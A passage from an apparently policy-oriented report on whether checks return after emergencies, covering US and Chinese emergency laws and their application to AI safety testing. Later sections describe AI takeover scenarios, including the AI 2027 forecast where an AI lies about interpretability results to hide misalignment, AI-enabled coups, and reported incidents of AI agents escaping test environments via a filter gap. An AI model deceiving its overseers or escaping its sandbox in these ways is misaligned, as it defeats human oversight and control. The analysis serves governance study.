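Both figures overstate how long a typical emergency lasts because they count only emergencies still in effect, and short ones soon drop out. A fairer measure includes every emergency that presidents declared before 24 June 2016. Of those 56 emergencies, 34 (61 percent) lasted at least ten years.

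The number of live emergencies is also rising. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted 41 in May 2023, and there were 47 in June 2026.

The oldest national emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran began. President Carter used it to freeze the Iranian government's assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Trump extended the emergency for another year on 3 November 2026. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), he explained that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still carrying out their 1981 agreements.

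Most of the long-lived emergencies, like this one, restrict foreign governments and foreigners, so they are weak evidence of whether checks return at home. The seven emergencies that the Brennan Center marks as not involving IEEPA, the sanctions law, are more relevant. Four ended fairly quickly: Hurricane Katrina after eight weeks, swine flu after a year, the 2019 border emergency after 23 months and COVID-19 after 37 months. The border emergency was declared again in 2025. The other three, over ships near Cuba, the September 11 attacks and Russian ships, are still in force.

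A president can also use an old emergency for a new purpose. The list records President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an amendment to Obama's cyberattack emergency, which was then eight years old. Biden therefore didn't have to declare and defend a separate emergency over AI.

### Three sets of powers that ended

During World War II, the War Production Board decided which American factories got steel and copper and what they could make with them. The board closed in November 1945, less than three months after Japan's surrender. Price controls lasted a year longer. Congress let them lapse briefly in the summer of 1946, and when it revived them, ranchers kept cattle off the market in protest. Truman dropped nearly all the remaining controls that November, four days after the Republicans won Congress.

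The production controls pass the one-year test, but the price controls narrowly fail it. Manufacturers and farmers were losing money under the controls, had lobbyists, and could point out that the war was clearly over. Shoppers noticed the shortages every day. But Congress kept rent control, and in 1950 its Defense Production Act gave the president much the same power over contracts.

Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act also expired on schedule, in March 2022, two years after Parliament granted them. Until then, the House of Commons renewed them every six months, by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. The votes still had some effect, because ministers facing unhappy members of their own party dropped some powers in advance. In autumn 2021, they gave up the power over potentially infectious people that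 the police had misused.

A few of the act's measures survived. Ministers extended some for six months, and Parliament permanently made it easier to watch court hearings remotely. Scotland passed its own law giving Scottish ministers lasting powers for future epidemics.

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act fails the test. Congress first set this power over business records to expire at the end of 2005, then extended the date nine times. The power lapsed on 15 March 2020, more than 14 years late.

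Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the bulk collection of phone records in June 2013. Congress banned it two years later, a month after the appeals court's ruling. The NSA gave up a smaller replacement program in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the replacement had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

The rest of section 215 ended although both chambers passed versions of a renewal in 2020. Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. For investigations begun after the lapse, the FBI had to use an older provision that covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. It could still use section 215 for investigations that had begun earlier.

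### Export controls and section 702

Six of the 91 emergencies have the same title, "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Congress kept letting its export law expire, and presidents declared emergencies to keep the rules in force. After the law lapsed in August 2001, the rules depended on an emergency for 17 years, until Congress gave them a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department probably relied on that act when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

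So an emergency power turned into an ordinary one, as the ratchet view predicts. But few people in Congress had wanted the controls to end. They disagreed about the details of a new law, and the emergency let them avoid settling the matter. Sanctions last for a similar reason. The people they hurt most are foreigners who can't vote, and a president who lifts them may look weak.

Surveillance under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder case because it affects Americans. It grew out of the warrantless program that President Bush authorized after September 11. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them. The requirement that a judge give approval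 before the government reads an American's messages has not returned.

Congress first set section 702 to expire at the end of 2012, then renewed it repeatedly. During the April 2024 renewal, an amendment that would have required a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The renewal also widened the range of companies that must cooperate. But the FBI had already tightened its own rules after criticism from the surveillance court and Congress. According to the government's annual transparency reports, the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023. The discretion view predicts this kind of improvement, although a later FBI director could loosen the rules again.

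The power lapsed in June 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that a Senate vote to advance an extension failed when seven Republicans joined the Democrats. The House then failed to pass a short extension on 11 June, the day before the deadline, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Privacy was only part of the dispute. Before the House vote, CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) attributed much of the doubt about the extension to an uproar over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence.

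The lapse did not stop the surveillance. The secret surveillance court approves the program's scope for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until the current approval expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) dates the latest approval to March 2026, so the agencies can probably continue until about March 2027. This may be why Congress didn't hurry. A month after the deadline, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that the urgency had faded.

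In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters want to do this through the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026) objected in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that this would extend the program just before power passes to a Democratic majority that would probably reform it. By 18 November, congressional leaders had not decided whether the defense bill would restore the law.

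### What comparisons between countries can establish

Case histories are easy to cherry-pick, so statistics from many countries are useful. Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one.

The figure is alarming, but the emergencies could be partly a result of the decline. Leaders who already plan to weaken courts and elections have a reason to declare an emergency.

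An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose we have records of 1,000 years of government across many countries, and in 100 of those years the leader is set on dismantling democracy. Suppose also that democracy declines in 20 percent of those 100 years and 3 percent of the other 900, and that emergencies have no effect on either rate.

| | Years | Years with decline | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
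| Emergency, hostile leader | 35 | 7 | 20% |
| Emergency, other leader | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| **All emergency years** | **135** | **10** | **7.4%** |
| No emergency, hostile leader | 65 | 13 | 20% |
| No emergency, other leader | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| **All other years** | **865** | **37** | **4.3%** |

Decline is 73 percent more common in the emergency years, even though the emergencies caused none of it. Controlling for economic growth or past coups would only partly solve the problem, because nobody has a good measure of a leader's intentions.

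Turkey fits both explanations. The government declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, used it to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees, and ended it two years later. Parliament promptly wrote several of the powers into ordinary law for another three years. Turkish democracy had also been declining well before the coup attempt.

*Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) partly avoids the problem by looking at natural disasters, which no leader can arrange. It found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But even if disasters strike more or less at random, a country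 with weak institutions may have both a permissive constitution and poor rescue services, which could also explain the extra deaths. The study also measures harm during emergencies better than recovery afterwards.

The best comparative evidence for optimism comes from the pandemic. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2021) surveyed more than 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often constrained national leaders. Judges checked whether governments had followed the proper procedure, weighed restrictions against the danger, and sometimes ordered officials to do more. This counts against Posner and Vermeule's view that judges and legislators step aside in a crisis. But a court can hear a case without changing much, and the survey was done in the middle of the pandemic, so it doesn't cover what happened afterward.

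There is less evidence on what happened afterward. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell et al., 2021) compared more than 140 countries and found that governments that violated democratic standards did not have lower death rates. Its data end too early to show whether the violations stopped. Oxford University's tracker of government responses ran until the end of 2022, by which time most countries had lifted their lockdowns and closures. Lockdowns were expensive and affected nearly everyone, so governments had strong reasons to end them. Powers that cost less and attract less notice may have lasted longer. Hungary's government, for example, replaced its pandemic emergency in 2022 with one based on the war in Ukraine, which let it keep ruling by decree.

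A better study would follow individual powers instead of whole countries. Researchers could list every power that a sample of governments took in March 2020, then record whether each was still in force, had lapsed or had become part of ordinary law one, three and five years later. They could also compare each power with the trend in that country before the pandemic. Leaders with bad intentions would still complicate the results, but less when researchers compare two powers held by the same leader.

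### Do sunset clauses lead to review?

A sunset clause is supposed to make someone ask whether a power is still necessary. How well it works depends heavily on who answers.

Emergency powers almost never expire when the person who holds them also decides whether to renew them. The 47 national emergencies still in effect have been renewed about 590 times in total, counting one renewal per anniversary. Only five of the 91 emergencies lapsed for lack of renewal, and President Obama had already replaced one of those five with a new emergency covering the same Russian property. An Iran emergency from 1995 technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late, but presidents have continued to renew it.

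The reviews meant to accompany these renewals work no better. At the 2023 hearing, its chair, Representative Scott Perry, said it was unclear who had received the spending reports that the National Emergencies Act requires, or whether anyone had written them.

Legislatures do somewhat better. Two of the nine extensions of section 215 changed the power. The other seven only postponed its expiry, five of them by three months or less. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. When it ended in 2017, parliament wrote milder versions of the emergency powers to search homes and restrict people's movements into ordinary law, with a new expiry date. It made them permanent in 2021.

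Britain's terrorism laws followed a similar pattern. Parliament rushed through "temporary provisions" after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, renewed and replaced them for about 25 years, and passed a permanent law in 2000.

When a power did expire, the reason often had nothing to do with whether it worked. Section 215 lapsed because of Trump's grievance against the FBI, and section 702 lapsed amid the fight over an appointment. A dispute over social media has kept the cyber information-sharing law on short extensions. A sunset clause reliably gives leverage to anyone who can block a renewal. It leads to a real review only if some of those people care about the power itself and know enough to judge it, as many members of Congress did after Snowden's leak.

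An expiry date is still worth having. Without one, opponents of section 215 would have had to pass a repeal and get the president to sign it.

### When checks come back

Neither view fits this whole record. Checks came back fairly quickly after emergencies that were visible, expensive and clearly over, which counts against the ratchet view. The discretion view fits surveillance poorly, because executives kept powers for many years and Congress mostly postponed their expiry. It fits the FBI's searches better, because the number of searches fell without a new warrant rule.

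Four conditions separate most of the checks that returned from those that did not.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The crisis has a recognizable end | World War II | For one faulty model, yes; for a race with China, no |
| Organized groups lose from the suspension | Production and price controls | For an order that stops a model, yes; for suspended safety tests, mostly no |
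| The power ends unless the legislature votes to keep it | Coronavirus Act, section 215 | Rarely so far |
| The public can see the power in use | Lockdowns; phone records after the leak | For consumer products, yes; for classified systems and secret vetting, no |

The second condition matters most for AI because it will probably make powers to stop AI lapse more easily than waivers that speed it up. A company whose model the government has halted loses money every day, and so do its customers. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, partly because a rich company and several allied governments wanted it lifted. By contrast, a developer that no longer has to run a slow safety test saves time and money, and the people who might be harmed are scattered and may not know that anyone waived the test.

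Competition could weaken that conclusion. A careful developer might want the tests restored if rivals were gaining an advantage by skipping them, and an insurer or a large customer might demand them anyway. A visible accident would also create victims who organize to bring the tests back. But a developer that benefits from the waiver has little reason to be the first to complain about it.

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board meets almost none of the four conditions. The race is open-ended, the suppliers have an interest in speed, no legislature has to vote on the board's waivers, and much of the work is secret. Congress could meet the third condition by making each waiver of an AI test expire after, say, six months unless Congress renewed it. It could also require the department to publish how many waivers it had granted and how many of the waived tests it had since carried out. If most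 of the tests were carried out within a year, that would be good evidence for the discretion view from AI itself.

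## China's mobilization and intelligence laws

China has great power over its AI companies and still makes them test their products, although the tests mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public. People who want to waive AI tests often point to China. Their argument that an American delay would help only China assumes that the Chinese government can order its AI companies to do anything and that those companies have no tests to pass.

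### The mobilization law of 2010, revised in 2026

China passed its National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010 and revised it for the first time on 28 August 2026. The revision took effect on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), mobilization means turning "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities" in response to threats to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests".

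China's National Defense Mobilization Law takes effect on October 1, 2026 (People's Daily (人民日报), *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on a full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. Article 14, which grants this power, has no provision ending their measures if the committee fails to approve them. Article 19 requires the state to lift mobilization measures once the threat has passed, but it sets no date.

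The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) concluded that China could probably invoke the law short of war and use it to mobilize civilian AI. The state newspaper Global Times dismissed talk of "lowering the threshold for war" in *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026). But the law's text does not require a war, and a threat to "development interests" might arguably include a severe embargo on chips.

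Article 8 requires the state to develop mobilization forces in "emerging fields". In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, an article in the Chinese military press, Tong (佟, 2026) interviewed two scholars about the revision. Xu Kui of the National Defense University said these fields include AI. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law said mobilization now extends to data and the allocation of computing power.

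Even in peacetime, companies must answer official surveys of what they could contribute. Those with assigned military research or production tasks must also stockpile the technology, data and software they would need, and hold drills. After a mobilization order, these companies must deliver on their military contracts, and their suppliers must put that work first, much as suppliers must for rated orders under the US Defense Production Act. The state compensates companies that take on such tasks for their direct economic losses, which may not include business lost when customers leave because of a delay.

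The government can also take property, a power the US act lost in 1953. The April draft, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), allowed it to take civilian resources if stockpiles ran short, and defined these as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods. A data center and its chips would easily fit that definition, but a model's weights might not. The draft covered only requisition, which is normally temporary. Lawmakers then added expropriation, which transfers ownership, to the chapter's title. At a local briefing on the final law, reported in 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026), officials said owners would get a receipt, get requisitioned goods back after use, and receive fair compensation for loss or damage.

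A company that objected would have few options. Under the draft, officials could compel it to comply and fine it. The draft provided no special appeal, and it paused lawsuits and administrative reviews that could not proceed normally because of a mobilization. According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), the final law adds a requirement that special wartime measures be necessary, reasonable and timely. A company could cite this requirement in an objection, but the requirement does not provide an independent judge to hear it.

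### Laws that need no mobilization

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 matters more in ordinary times, because agencies can use it without an emergency. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law", in the rough translation of *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. These agencies include state security, police and military intelligence bodies, according to China Justice Observer.

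The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. It requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, though the agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial amount for a large AI developer. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) also requires telecom and internet companies to provide "necessary support and assistance" in espionage investigations.

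The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" incidents such as riots (Standing Committee [全国人民代表大会常务委员会], *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024). The 2007 version already let governments take property in an emergency, but they had to return it afterwards and pay compensation (translated in National Health Commission, *Emergency Response Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2019).

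| Law | Who can use it | What a company must do | Compensation or appeal | Does it need an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilization law | The legislature's Standing Committee; the cabinet and military commission if urgent | Prepare in peacetime; after an order, put military work first and give up property | Direct losses; no special appeal in the draft | Yes, except for preparation |
| Intelligence law | State security, police and military intelligence | Support, assist and cooperate | Payment for requisitioned property; a right to report abuses | No |
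| Data Security Law | Police and state security | Hand over data after an approved request | None specified for data requests | No |
| Emergency Response Law | National and local governments | Lend equipment and premises | Return of property, and compensation | Yes, but not a nationwide one |

### How far does Article 7 reach?

*China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, describes the intelligence law as giving citizens a duty to cooperate. Others put more weight on the words "in accordance with the law". In 2018 lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, argued that no Chinese law let the state force the company to build secret access into its equipment. On this reading, Article 7 is a general principle, and an agency needs a more specific power to make any particular demand.

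Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that a company would have no practical way to refuse, whatever the text meant. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese laws at Yale, thinks critics often overstate what the article means, but that its exact meaning matters little because the state has other ways to press a company. They read the text differently but largely agree that a Chinese company can't count on it for protection.

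American law can be just as compulsory. Companies had to obey surveillance orders under section 702, for example, but they could challenge an order before a judge. Yahoo did so in 2007 under a predecessor law and lost. Anthropic sued the Pentagon publicly and won one of its two cases while the dispute was still going on. A Chinese developer that sued the army over the terms of a contract would have to do so in courts that, like the army, answer to the Communist Party.

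### What China has done with AI companies

Samantha Hoffman, who studies Chinese mobilization, argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the draft law treats a model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as "a mobilizable asset". She bases this on the draft's wording and on military writing about mobilization, and gives no example of officials taking over a model. Datenna goes further, claiming that the new article on data removes any real legal barrier between Chinese companies and the military. That is an overstatement, because the article allows the state to collect and use mobilization data only "in accordance with law", though weak courts make that limit hard to enforce.

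The better-known cases of state direction did not involve mobilization. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with a government that can often get its way without issuing a formal order.

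The reported order on chips also suggests that state control can slow China's AI developers. Officials apparently wanted companies to rely on Chinese suppliers, which may help the country in the long run but leaves developers with fewer good chips now.

### Tests before public release

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of models that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to register them and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). Providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. The United States has no federal equivalent, since its vetting is voluntary.

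A technical standard issued in April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk for the assessment to cover, and an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added AI risk monitoring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A model that gives approved answers about Chinese politics could pass the assessment and still be good at breaking into computers. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two high risk, partly because amateurs could use them to produce complete attack programs.

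Tests for the worst dangers are mostly voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

The Interim Measures also leave a large gap because they apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer can use a new model internally, or supply it only to the army, without the assessment. The military may have its own tests, as the Pentagon does, but outsiders can't see them. According to the Institute for the Study of War, articles in the army's newspaper describe a future in which AI identifies targets and human commanders still make the critical decisions. The articles show what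 some officers want from AI, but not how carefully anyone would test it before use.

The government would therefore not need to suspend the Interim Measures for military work during a mobilization. For public chatbots, the political part of the assessment would probably get stricter, because the draft law directed officials to tighten control of online platforms after a mobilization order. Safety testing would be easier to drop. The draft allowed officials to take "other special measures" as needed, and a regulator who wanted a useful model released quickly could also approve it after a cursory review.

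### AI as a possible disaster

Chinese officials also plan for emergencies that AI itself might cause. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards to monitor and prevent. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September a national standards committee issued a guide for companies, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. The committee's separate, nonbinding safety framework identifies loss of human control as a risk.

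The guide follows the four phases of the Emergency Response Law: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. In a paper first published in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese policy is weakest before an emergency begins. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Each frontier developer would have to publish a policy stating which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results would trigger extra precautions, and what those precautions are. For example, a developer might commit to restricting access to a model once it could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Regulators would also require tests for catastrophic risks.

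The proposal resembles California's SB 53 and could catch a danger before anyone needs emergency powers. As with other such policies, a developer may set its own thresholds too high. The proposal would also have to cover internal use to prevent an escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment in July.

The 2024 revision of China's Emergency Response Law may not make it easier to learn about an AI accident. The revised law requires governments to disclose emergencies promptly and bans concealment, according to China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024). But Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) reported that the revision also tightened government surveillance of news coverage. Under the law, officials should report an accident to their superiors quickly, but a journalist who hears about it first may have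 trouble publishing.

### What the argument about China can rest on

An American who wants to suspend checks because of China can reasonably say that the Chinese state could direct its AI companies faster, and with less resistance, than Washington could. They can also say that China's public rules don't cover military and internal uses. But the same is largely true of the Pentagon's classified systems, so this exemption is a weak reason to drop the tests the Pentagon still has. The claim that Chinese companies release models to the public without any checks is false.

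Even if the claim were true, it would matter how long a check delays a release. Suppose American models are 90 days ahead of Chinese ones, and each American model waits 30 days for a test before release. The lead in released models falls to 60 days and stays there, because the developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. If Chinese models also wait 30 days for an assessment, the lead returns to 90 days. The lead would shrink further if developers needed the revenue or user data from each release to build the next one, or if each test took longer than the last. Regulators in both countries could publish how long their reviews take, which would show whether American reviews put developers at a disadvantage.

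Chinese officials could likewise cite Hegseth's January memorandum as a reason to hurry their own tests. Each government would then be dropping checks because the other had, and neither would gain a lasting lead.

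## Suspended safety tests in AI takeover scenarios

If governments drop AI tests to keep up with each other, the worst result people fear is an AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of a society's most important decisions and people can't regain it. Some researchers think a crisis would make a takeover more likely, because the people in charge might skip the tests meant to catch a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

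The argument is a chain of four claims:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A crisis leads officials or executives to skip a release gate | They have the power to skip it and would have kept it in calmer times |
| A misaligned model starts doing important work untested | The gate would have caught the model, and the work gives it access to something that matters |
| The crisis also weakens the people who would notice | Monitors, inspectors or reporters would otherwise have seen the problem in time |
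| By the time the checks return, removing the model is costly | People depend on the model, or it has spread beyond their reach |

The Pentagon's recent conduct supports parts of these scenarios. Hegseth's board can waive tests, and Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. The department also gave itself six months to stop using Claude, though nobody had suggested that the model was resisting removal.

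The second claim has much less evidence. For it to be true, a model would have to be misaligned in a way that leads it to seek control, and a test would have to be good enough to reveal that.

The four claims are also not independent. A single war could cause the skipped test, the secrecy and the dependence, so the whole chain is more likely than the product of the claims' separate probabilities.

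### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known version of the argument is Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast in which a company called OpenBrain uses AI to do much of its research. Its staff discover that the AI has been lying about the results of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its inner workings. They suspect it lied because the research could expose its misalignment. The news leaks and causes an outcry, but China is only a few months behind.

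In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders and senior defense officials must decide whether to carry on or go back to a less capable model, and the story splits at this decision. AI 2027's summary points out that they "stand to lose a lot of power" if they slow down.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Carry on after some quick fixes | Return to an older model and bring in outside researchers |
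| Special powers | The US and China create economic zones where a robot economy can grow without the usual red tape | The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival US projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
| Result | The AI gains control and wipes out humanity | Researchers build AI they can trust, but a small committee controls it |

In the race ending, the researchers find the warning signs, but their superiors overrule them because the evidence is speculative and the rival is close. Better tests alone would not have helped much, since someone with less to lose from a delay also needed the power to order one.

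The special zones later let the AI run factories that build more robots, so removing it gets harder every month. In the slowdown ending, the government uses the Defense Production Act to increase OpenBrain's lead, which gives the company time to spend on safety. A real president who tried this might lose in court. Both endings involve emergency powers, and the outcome depends largely on whether the people in charge use them to build faster or to make time for safety work.

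A scenario can help identify the decisions that could change the outcome, but it can't show how likely these events are. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote theirs by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and a long story can feel convincing even when it is unlikely that every step will come true.

In late 2025, the team moved its forecasts to later dates. In 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan it recommends, though it had not recommended the slowdown ending. In the plan, the US and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Thomas Larsen, a member of the team, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

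A verified agreement would remove the main reason officials in the race ending had for continuing. But it is much harder to get than a presidential order, and each country would need a way to detect cheating.

### When people misuse the emergency

A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a different danger. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could stop them by refusing. If AI can do their work, a leader needs far fewer people to agree. The AI might be openly loyal to that leader, or an insider might have secretly trained that loyalty into it. A small group might also have exclusive access to the most capable models.

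An emergency would help people plotting to seize power. A president could cite a war to justify quickly putting obedient AI systems into the army, and then classify their instructions.

AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups call for different checks. In a takeover, the AI does something nobody asked for, whereas a coup relies on it following the orders of someone trying to seize power. A perfectly obedient model could therefore pass every test for misalignment and still be ideal for a coup. To detect that risk, an outsider would have to examine whose orders the model follows and which orders it refuses.

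The remedies can also conflict. Moving all advanced AI into one guarded government project might make it harder for a misaligned model to escape, but easier for a president to misuse an obedient one. The slowdown ending of AI 2027, for example, avoids an AI takeover by leaving a handful of people with enormous power.

### Crisis clauses in company safety policies

Developers have written crisis exceptions into their own rules. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. But it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was an emergency in which a rogue state's reckless AI development would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help with the defense. Anthropic would act only in consultation with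 governments, and would make its case publicly "to the extent possible".

The exception was narrow, but consulting a government is a weak safeguard if the same government is asking for the tests to be dropped. The clause also set no time limit and did not require Anthropic to run the skipped tests afterwards.

A single competitor could trigger OpenAI's exception, even without a catastrophe. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that, under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company "may 'adjust'" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

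Anthropic has since dropped its emergency clause, along with much of the promise that the clause qualified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, although it might lower them if a rival reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the safeguards that the company plans to maintain whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

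The 2026 policy promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its competitors at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is roughly what the decision-makers in AI 2027 face. Anthropic would then only "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if one developer stopped and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This is a serious argument and may well be right about a long pause, but it allows ordinary competition to excuse what previously required an extreme emergency.

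The new policy makes such a decision more visible. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. The company can still withhold material to comply with national security restrictions, but it must disclose that it has done so. In a war, readers might therefore know that material had been withheld but not what it contained.

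A company can relax its own rules without a crisis clause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI promises in the framework to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level of risk until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework is voluntary, although EU law requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August 2026.

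California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and explain any material change to its safety framework within 30 days. A developer that weakened its rules in a crisis would therefore leave a public record, but a dangerous model could be in use for weeks before that record appeared. Models used inside a company may get less attention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under California and EU law, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

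### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

A crisis can also tighten checks. By August 2026, OpenAI was worried about the July escape that reached Hugging Face's systems and about early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. TechSpot reported that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, and said in *Path to Astra* that this required stronger safeguards.

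On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got onto the internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

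Work resumed on 1 October after an 11-day halt, with tighter security and no live internet access for frontier training. During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power.

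The halt is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes stop work to its own disadvantage, even with competitors close behind. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do in a war. OpenAI's own model had caused the problem, so more checks were the obvious response. In a war the danger comes from an enemy, and a safety test can look like an obstacle to countering that danger. An 11-day halt is also a much smaller sacrifice than the years of caution the AI 2027 team now recommends.

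OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company had evidently missed these, but it is unclear whether any of them would have justified a longer halt.

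### How much does a skipped gate add to the risk?

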